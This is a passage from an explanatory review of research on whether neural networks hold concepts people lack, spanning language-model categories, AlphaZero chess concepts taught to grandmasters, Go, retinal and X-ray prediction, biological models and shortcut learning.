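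The autoencoder could also be responsible. Through feature absorption, a feature for yellow tools might activate in place of one for shovels. However, autoencoders designed to reduce absorption gave broadly similar results, so absorption is probably not the main cause. Restoring the lost features would be more informative. If the model's answers about yellow shovels then stayed the same, the loss would have little to do with its concept of a shovel.

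### Explaining a mismatch

When a model sorts things differently from people, it may be using a different concept, it may have learned the human concept poorly, or the prompt may have led to an unusual answer. Suppose a model accepts "cough" and "dough" as a rhyme. If the prompt caused the mistake, asking how the words sound might be enough to correct it. If the model has learned rhyme poorly, it might accept this pair but reject "love" and "move", with no clear pattern. If its concept of rhyme is based on spelling, it should accept any pair of words whose endings are spelled the same and use such pairs in poems it writes.

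| Test | Different concept | Poorly learned concept | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the wording or the task | The same mismatch remains | Errors remain but vary | The mismatch shrinks or changes |
| Use one rule to predict new answers | The rule works across tasks | No simple rule works well | The rule works only for some prompts |
| Train the model on more examples of human usage | The mismatch may persist | The errors become rarer | The effect is hard to predict |

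Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, showed that a language model's similarity judgements can depend heavily on the task. They measured the similarities among 30 tools, reptiles and amphibians in three ways, for both people and GPT-3: by listing features, by choosing which of two words was closer to a third, and by rating pairs. Any two of the three sets of human similarities shared between 72% and 96% of their variation, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgements from Americans. GPT-3's pair ratings accounted for less than half the variation in the similarities from its feature lists or its choices. GPT-3 is an old model, but this suggests that a single task is not enough to infer that a model has a strange concept.

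Shani and colleagues found a likely case of poor learning. Larger models matched human categories better than smaller ones in the four languages other than English, but not in English. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contains less non-English text, since larger models have probably seen more of that text.

The evidence that language models have a different concept is weaker. DeepSeek-R1's consistent errors are a promising place to look, but a researcher would have to work out the rule behind them and use it to predict the model's answers to new examples and new kinds of task. Finding the same rule in separately trained models would also be evidence, but less strong than it is for image networks, because language models learn from much of the same text.

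A rule that passes these tests may still be a human one. Poets call "cough" and "dough" an eye rhyme, so a model that judged rhymes by spelling would be using a familiar human concept but mislabeling it as rhyme.

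## Have people learned concepts found inside a chess program?

A language model that shares a category with people may have copied it from their writing. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, avoids this problem because it started with random weights and learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Any concept it shares with chess players must come from the game. If it has other concepts that help it win, players may have missed them in centuries of study.

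AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, plus an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

### Familiar ideas in a self-taught player

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including a former world chess champion, looked in AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already have. They programmed 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores things like king safety. They trained a probe for each concept on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw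 input and on the activations of an untrained network.

Probes could read many of the concepts. They often did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. In the trained network, their accuracy typically rose over the first ten of its 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. AlphaZero also came to value the pieces much as people do. Stockfish's "imbalance" score was an exception. Probes could read it in early layers but not in the last one, and it added almost nothing to the network's estimate of the result, so the network carried this information but did not appear to rely on it.

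Some results suggest that AlphaZero's concepts are not identical to human ones. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as AlphaZero improved, but later became harder again. McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns without using labels, and could not explain most of those they found in the later layers. These patterns might include non-human concepts, but they might also be intermediate steps in choosing a move.

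### Explaining a plan with a direction

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack, starting from AlphaZero's plans. For any position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play (a sequence of moves for both sides) and many rejected lines. If the plan behind the preferred line is to make White's pieces more active, for example, the network's direction for active pieces should give higher readings along that line than along the rejected ones.

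The researchers therefore searched for a vector *v* that satisfies this condition at every step and has as few large entries as possible:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜⱼ for every *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *J*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the layer's activation vector after *t* moves of the preferred line, which is *T* moves long, and *z*⁻ₜⱼ is its counterpart in a rejected line that branches off at move *j*. Using several branching points narrows down the possible concept vectors. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution.

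As written, a vector of zeros would meet every condition, so in practice the conditions must also require a minimum difference. Suppose the minimum is 1 and the layer has three units. The preferred line gives activations of (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 1, 0), while a rejected line gives (1, 1, 2) and then (1, 2, 1). The smallest solution is *v* = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first unit. Half of that unit's activation is higher in the preferred line by 1 at the first step and by 1.5 at the second.

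A plan can also be good because it prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, and then the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept those in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on Elo, the standard chess rating, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The difference between them must come from something AlphaZero learned late in its training.

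### Testing for usefulness and novelty

Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected positions in which the vector satisfied the same inequalities and randomly split them into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained the student to imitate the finished program's move probabilities on the training set, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the test set.

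The choice of student removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the rest, the researchers compared training on examples of a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on the examples learned the concept's test positions faster. They also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was probably good chess in general. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, a student reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

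The researchers then checked whether each concept was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection of activations. A concept's novelty score is

min over β of ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

where the *h*ᵢ are directions from human games and the *a*ᵢ are directions from AlphaZero's. Each term is the error that remains after rebuilding *v* as well as possible from one set. For example, take *v* = (0.6, 0.8), with (1, 0) as the only human direction and (0, 1) as the only AlphaZero direction. The errors are 0.64 and 0.36, so the score is 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left, so about 17 or 18 of every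 1,000 original candidates survived.

Schut and colleagues had chosen which layers to search by a related comparison of ranks, calculated from 17,184 positions of each kind. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions it contains. For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) together have a rank of 1, and adding (0, 1) raises it to 2.

| | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
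| Raw input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games have slightly fewer independent directions than human games in the raw input but about 5% more at layer 19, so more varied positions don't seem to explain the difference at that layer. Schut and colleagues take this difference as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones.

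Another possible explanation is that AlphaZero's network, which learned from AlphaZero's games, simply distinguishes more finely among the kinds of position it trained on. The same bias affects the novelty score, since the concept vectors also came from those games. A database of human games also records only what people played, which is less than what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom appears in games because opponents prevent it. The filter is a sensible way to discard clearly familiar concepts, but passing it is weak evidence that nobody has the concept.

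### A retreat and a sacrifice

In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened Black king. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, a rook capture on the h5 square. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen to White's back row to start regrouping the pieces on the other side of the board. This plan relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept loosely as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

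Another concept is harder to describe. In one position that illustrates it, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that the pawn move has weakened the Black king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up a queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, despite exchanging 9 points for 6 on the usual scale. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

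In a second position for this concept, White starts with a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans use short-term tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to gain a long-term advantage, but they say it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common. They also examined how the concept's vector relates to those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links fit the examples but don't define the concept.

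### Four world champions

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they chose a move in four positions per concept. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned positions to the first and third phases. The players never saw a name or description for any concept, or learned which positions illustrated the same concept. Each player saw 36 to 48 positions, counting repeated positions twice.

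The table shows how often each player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players matched AlphaZero in 25% of positions before the lesson and 47% after. On the concept with the bishop on g5, one player went from none of four to two of four. The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one said a move was "something new". They also found some ideas "not natural", and one player called a solution "hard to spot" even after seeing it.

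All four players improved, but the numbers are small, and nearly half of the total gain came from one player. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error looks too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 positions give a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error, which is encouraging but much less decisive.

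The study also had no control condition for people, although it had one for the student networks. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster might start looking harder for quiet or counterintuitive moves in every position. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely in players who routinely search for unusual ideas. A simple check would be to test players on positions for a concept they had not studied as well. If scores rose just as much on those, the players would have learned a general habit rather than a particular concept.

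Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of learning, because the program can strongly favour one of two moves that are about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and examined the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which Black has two main replies that experts consider equal. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two favoured the other reply almost as strongly. A player who learns to match one network may therefore learn some of its arbitrary preferences. This isn't a problem when only one plan works, as with Qc1. In other positions, it would be better to use a separate engine to measure how much each move weakens the player's position.

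### New concepts or new combinations

The players may have learned when to use ideas they already had. Chess players know about provoking a pawn move and sacrificing a queen, and they can follow AlphaZero's reasoning once they see the moves. Schut and colleagues reply that using a familiar idea in a particular type of position can still be new, and that describing any concept in ordinary language makes it sound like existing ones.

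The players' first attempts give this reply some support. World champions know the parts of these plans as well as anyone, yet they found only a quarter of the moves, perhaps because they lacked a sense of which ideas to prioritize. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in a given position, whereas AlphaZero gives less weight to the number of pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. They add that people play to beat opponents who get tired and run short of time, while AlphaZero learned to play the best move. On this account, AlphaZero ranks familiar concepts differently from people, much like an image network that gives texture more weight than people do.

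The study did not test whether the players had grasped what a concept's positions share, which it would need to do to show that they had learned a new concept. It could have given players a mixed set of new positions and asked them to pick out those that belong with the examples. One grandmaster clearly explained which squares the quiet queen move protects and what it prepares, but this explained a single move rather than what the positions share. Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that somebody can both use and communicate. The players' scores are modest evidence of use, but nobody has yet communicated what unites the positions.

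### Shuffled pieces

A concept should also work in unfamiliar settings. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used this variant to test human concepts in a different program, a transformer that chooses moves without search. The program plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but Chess960 at nearly amateur level.

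Experts chose 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on the transformer's activations for ordinary positions, then tested them on both ordinary and Chess960 positions. The most accurate probe was adapted from the method of Schut and colleagues.

| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 86% | 75% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 85% | 76% |
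| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares) | 84% | 72% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83% | 77% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78% | 71% |
| Control of the centre | 77% | 73% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on memorised patterns rather than real understanding. They report a drop of 10–20% in their summary, but accuracy fell by only 1 to 12 percentage points across the three probes, and the table above shows that the probes kept most of their advantage over guessing. The loss may also come from the probes. A probe trained on ordinary positions can pick up details that happen to accompany a concept there, even if the network represents the concept more generally. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did no better on average, but 240 examples are very few for a layer with 1,024 activations per token.

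Lomasov and colleagues also found that probe accuracy fell from 70–85% in early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe the deeper layers as "alien", which goes beyond the evidence. A layer close to the final move may discard information about the centre once the network has used it, and a failed probe doesn't show what replaced that information. High accuracy in early layers is also hard to interpret, because some of these concepts can be read almost directly from the board. McGrath and colleagues controlled for this with probes on the raw input and an untrained network, but Lomasov and colleagues report neither comparison.

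Shuffled positions would also be a good test of AlphaZero's concepts. If grandmasters could apply what they had learned from ordinary positions to Chess960, their improvement would be hard to attribute to familiarity with particular arrangements of pieces.

### Go after move 37

There is much more data on what people have learned from Go programs than from chess programs, but less on the concepts involved. The best-known case is move 37, from AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, a study of how people learn from algorithms, reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

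That figure measures how unusual the move was, not whether people lacked the idea behind it. A single move is also not enough to establish a concept. AlphaGo may have found the move mostly by searching through continuations, without a general category that would apply to other positions. To show that it had such a category, researchers would have to find other positions in which the same pattern in the network leads to similar moves, as Schut and colleagues did for chess.

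Professional Go changed in the years after move 37. Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They scored each move by comparing its chance of winning with that of the move KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, rated best. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

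Players also began to play new sequences earlier in the game. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence new to their records. This move had tended to come later over time because the records keep growing, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. Such moves also became better. Before superhuman programs arrived, they scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the quality index, after adjustments for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved as well.

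Memorising the programs' moves could explain some of this improvement, but not all of it. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a new sequence that players could not have memorised. Players' replies improved as well when their opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

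*Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a natural experiment that makes it less likely that other changes around 2016 caused the rise. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

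The change looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its earlier level. When he mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves, some existing groups of openings had expanded a little, but no new ones had appeared. Players in the 1920s and 1930s had explored far more new openings without computers.

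These findings are compatible, because Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves, and his map shows broad families of openings. Players can follow a traditional opening and still choose a better ninth move, which Shin and colleagues would count as an improvement and possibly as a novelty. But neither study identifies a concept. Players may have learned a new way of grouping positions, or they may have learned from the programs that some familiar moves were better than their teachers had thought.

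## Do scientific models track categories that experts lack?

Chess programs learn from a game with fixed rules, whereas networks in medicine and biology learn from measurements of the world. A pattern that helps such a network predict could reflect something in the body that specialists have missed, or only how hospitals collected the data. In the best-known cases, the network predicts a familiar category, such as a patient's sex, but the pattern it uses to do so may be new.

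### Sex from a photograph of the eye

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The photographs show blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea, a small pit that provides sharp central vision. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) showed that networks trained on photographs from 284,335 patients could tell whether a patient was a man or a woman, which specialists could not do from such photographs.

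The networks had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97, which means that they gave a random man's photograph a higher "male" score than a random woman's 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The result was the same for 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 patients from EyePACS, an American screening service. These people were not in the training data, but the training photographs came from the same two sources, so the tests could not rule out that the networks used a cue found only in those collections.

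Poplin and colleagues also made heat maps of the regions that influenced each prediction. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks, which may not have relied on the same cues as the accurate ones. A heat map also shows only where a cue is, so if the disc is highlighted, the cue could be its size, its colour or the sharpness of its edge.

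### Five signs that people could learn

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to turn a network's cues into signs that people could use. They trained a network on about 3,300 photographs, all of healthy eyes because some diseases are more common in one sex. Trained on so few photographs, the network reached an AUC of only 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another.

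The researchers then studied heat maps, along with photographs they had altered to shift the network's prediction toward male or female. The "male" versions gained vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these observations they wrote 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine passed a test on 100 new photographs, and five of those passed again on another 400. The five were that men's retinal vessels have more junctions, more branches and a greater total length, that they cover more of the upper outer part of the retina, and that the area around the optic disc is darker in men.

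These differences are small. Men averaged 349 vessel junctions and women 333, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone comparing a man's eye with a woman's and always choosing the one with more junctions would pick the man's about 58% of the time. Combining the signs may not help much, since junctions, branches and total length all describe the same vessels. The second test was necessary because the gap in branches was 1.07 standard deviations in the first sample but 0.27 in the second.

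Delavari and colleagues next showed 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical training 100 pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the man's eye in each. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, both no better than guessing. After a 15-minute lesson that described the signs and included 50 practice pairs with feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

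An AUC is the share of such pairs that a network ranks correctly, so we can compare the networks' scores directly with people's. After the lesson, people scored about 16 percentage points above chance, and the small network scored 16 to 23 points above it. People therefore reached between 70% and all of the small network's advantage over chance, but only about a third of the 47-point advantage of Poplin and colleagues' networks.

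The signs may account for less than this, because people could have learned other cues from the practice pairs. The study had no group that practised with feedback but wasn't told about the signs, which would have helped separate the two effects. Delavari and colleagues also don't report a classifier built on the five signs alone. They didn't test whether changing a sign changes the network's output, so the signs may be real differences between men's and women's eyes that the network doesn't use.

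Researchers have since had more success with measurements that clinicians chose. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) used a simple statistical model with 42 measurements, including colours around the optic disc and the angles of the main vessels. In the group's earlier work, the model identified the sex of 80.4% of people over 40. Women's optic discs were more oval, their vessels were closer to the fovea and the area around the disc was greener.

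Yamashita and colleagues compare this with 97% accuracy for deep networks, but that figure was an AUC of 0.97. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to about 91% accuracy. Ordinary measurements would then provide about three-quarters of the network's advantage over guessing, though the comparison is rough because the studies covered different populations. The rest could come from an unfamiliar pattern or from more measurements of the same sort.

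A follow-up on eyes damaged by diabetes, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), has so far produced only hypotheses. Delavari's group matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity, and their networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the area around the fovea in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, but the group did not measure particular signs.

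### Race from X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social rather than biological category. On held-out data and data from hospitals not used in training, AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans. The AUC for mammograms was 0.81.

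The researchers tested whether obvious differences between groups of patients could explain this.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index only | 0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.95–0.96 (Black patients) |

They also removed the broad shapes from X-rays until no anatomy was recognisable, and the networks still did well. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (2021), divided chest X-rays into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Using only one square gave an AUC between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on its position.

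The information is therefore spread across the image, and no single cue on the list explains it. But most of these tests isolate or remove one cue at a time, and a network can be very accurate by adding up many faint cues, as networks do with non-robust features. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

*Reading Race* also describes a network trained to detect disease. When the researchers froze it and trained only a new final layer, it identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. This probe result does not show that the network used race in diagnosis, but the possibility is a practical concern because a radiologist looking at the same X-ray could not tell if it did.

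*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) generated altered X-rays to find the cues a classifier used to predict race. The classifier was more likely to predict that a patient was Black when the skeleton stood out more, and less likely to do so when the upper lungs were larger or the collarbones sat higher. A panel of experts suggested that the collarbone cue reflected whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. But that explanation predicted the opposite effect, and so did one based on curvature of the spine. The researchers could describe the cue in plain words but did not know why it worked.

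### Unlabelled features in proteins and genomes

Biology has large databases of known categories, so researchers can check a model's features against them. Protein language models learn by predicting missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In the InterPLM project (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on one such model, ESM-2. Up to 2,548 autoencoder features in a single layer matched database labels, covering as many as 143 known concepts, such as sites where a protein binds to another molecule. At most 46 of the model's individual units in a layer matched labels. Other autoencoder features matched no label but responded to what looked like coherent groups of sequences.

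As in network dissection, a feature without a label may still match a familiar concept. One InterPLM feature responded to the Nudix box, a well-known short pattern in some enzymes. It was also active on a protein whose database entry did not mention the pattern, and a second database confirmed the pattern was there. The model's prediction was correct, but it concerned a category biologists already had.

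The clearest features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, also match categories biologists already had. Some mark the boundaries of the coding parts of genes, and one marks viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes. The viral feature also responds to fragments of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. Biologists already knew how these fragments relate to viruses, but the model learned the relationship from sequences alone.

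To show that an unlabelled feature tracks a new biological category, researchers would have to find another property shared by the proteins that activate it. For instance, they could alter the stretch of each protein that activates the feature and test whether proteins from different families lose the same function.

### A blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

The interpretability company Goodfire looked for a new medical sign inside Pleiades, a model of human DNA built by the company Prima Mente. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells. Prima Mente used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The samples came from an Oxford study of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

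Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how a sparse autoencoder led to the biomarker. Nine of the autoencoder's features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated closely with DNA fragment length. This was surprising because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA.

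Goodfire then tested fragment length without the large model. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates, it kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in repeated samples of the training data. It tested a simple classifier that used these 11 on 25 people from a separate study.

| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
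| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The fragment-length result is probably better than chance, but the intervals overlap so much that data from 25 people cannot show whether length is a better guide than methylation. The combined classifier did not detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which is some evidence that it does not just respond to any brain disease.

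In *Life Sciences*, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. Goodfire is more cautious in its account of the study. It acknowledges that fragment length might reflect a quirk of data collection rather than the disease, and says tests on larger groups are under way.

If the finding holds up, it will be a new fact about a concept people already had. Biologists have long measured fragment length, use it in research on detecting cancer, and know why some lengths are common. For example, a fragment of about 167 DNA letters is the stretch that wraps around one of the protein spools that package DNA, plus a short linking piece. The model led researchers to a measurement they might not have tried for this disease.

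### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed by relying on a cue that does not hold outside their data. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which a network might succeed on a vast, poorly understood data set because it tracks something that does hold in new data, but that people can't easily recognise and have no concept for. Scientists would then be able to predict things they don't understand.

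Boge calls the structures responsible "functional concept proxies". They give a network abilities similar to or better than those that concepts give people, but they fail in some circumstances where a concept would not. He doesn't call them concepts because he expects more of a concept. For example, its user should be able to combine it freely with other concepts and use it when its object is absent. A dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat, seems to combine ideas of individuals with ideas of roles. Under Freiesleben's less demanding standard, a proxy counts as a concept if it sorts new cases and helps with a task.

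One of Boge's examples of scientific success is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In about two-thirds of the cases in a 2020 competition, its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. He quotes a staff member at the protein-folding game Foldit, who said AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly improving our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its shape. An Actually Smart Hans would look like this from the outside. But accuracy alone doesn't show that AlphaFold2 has a category biologists lack, since it could instead be combining known principles in a calculation too long for anyone to follow.

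Medicine has several known examples of the Clever Hans problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists quirks that medical networks have exploited, including the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, surgeons' ink marks on skin, and chest drains. A chest drain is a tube used to treat certain lung conditions, so a network that detects the tube may do well on patients who have already been diagnosed and badly on those who still need a diagnosis.

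### Telling the two apart

One way to test whether a cue is specific to one dataset is to try the network at another hospital or on another machine. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a network trained on UK Biobank photographs had an accuracy of 86.5% there and 78.6% at an eye hospital. The drop came mainly from eyes with disease at the fovea, where accuracy was 69.4%. For healthy eyes it was 85.4%, close to the UK Biobank figure. The hospital sample had only 252 photographs, but the result is good evidence that the cue is not a quirk of UK Biobank.

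*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* applied the same test to ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex carried over to other institutions, but predictions of race did not. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between the patient groups.

Race prediction from chest X-rays carries over to other hospitals, and it also worked when Gichoya and colleagues used data from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. They took this as evidence that local differences in how staff take X-rays don't explain the predictions. But if many hospitals use portable machines more often for patients of one race, a network can predict race at each of them by detecting portable machines.

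Later studies suggest that the way staff take X-rays affects how well networks recognize race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that reducing the influence of technical settings also reduced underdiagnosis in underserved groups. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a network had confidently classified as coming from White or Asian patients, and found mainly differences in procedure and context, not anatomy. Because the method describes differences in ordinary language, it could miss a pattern that is hard to put into words. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) found that cropping X-rays to the lungs made networks rely less on racial cues without making their diagnoses worse. At least some of the signal therefore seems unnecessary for diagnosis, and a hidden anatomical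 sign of race looks less likely than it did in 2022.

A second kind of evidence is a physical difference that researchers can measure with another instrument. Yamashita and colleagues found that people of either sex whose retinas look more typically male tend to have longer eyeballs, which clinicians measure directly. Women's retinas are also thinner, even after adjusting for eye length, according to *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*. These differences make it plausible that networks detect something real in the eye. To connect them to a particular network, researchers could test it on men and women with eyes of the same length. If the network became much less accurate, length would explain part of its success.

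The strongest test is an experiment that changes the suspected cause. This could be simple for X-rays if staff used a realistic model of a chest, which would spare patients extra radiation. They could vary the machine, the settings and the direction of the beam while keeping the anatomy the same, and see whether the network's prediction of race changes. For the Alzheimer's marker, a laboratory could split each blood sample in two and delay processing one half. If the delay shifted fragment lengths as much as the disease appears to, differences in handling could explain the result.

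A comparable experiment on the retina is harder. Yamashita and colleagues suspect that sex hormones influence the retina's appearance, partly because their model identifies sex more accurately in older children than in younger ones. Researchers could photograph people's retinas before and after they start hormone treatment for medical reasons. If the network's score moved in the expected direction, with the same camera and a comparison group of the same age, the cue would have to be something in the eye that hormones affect. The photographs that changed most would also be a good place to look for a sign nobody has described.

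## Can a model put its own concepts into words?

Delavari and colleagues had to work out what a retinal network was responding to, because an image network cannot describe anything. A language model can describe things, including its own activity. Accurate descriptions would let people quickly learn a concept that only the model has, but the model can also write equally fluent descriptions that are false.

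### Why coin new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that people need new words for machine concepts, much as chess players needed "fork" and "pin". A single word, such as "house" in "houseboat", is easier to combine with other words than a paragraph of explanation. Words that people adopt also tend to have a useful level of detail. Few words are as general as "thing", and nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around a table.

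A new word can also prevent a hasty interpretation. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call the neuron's concept something like "sentiment-M", to remind readers that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has found yet.

Hewitt and colleagues also answer several objections. They cite the nervous system of a tiny worm, which biologists still don't understand well despite mapping every connection, as a reason to doubt that a complete map of a network's circuits would explain everything. They also expect superhuman models to widen the gap between people and machines, while others expect it to close as models improve.

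A more serious objection is that a long description in existing words would be enough. If that description is only cumbersome, a new word mainly saves effort, and somebody still has to explain what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Pierucci and colleagues describe the same difference as one between designating and interpreting.

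### Teaching a frozen model a word

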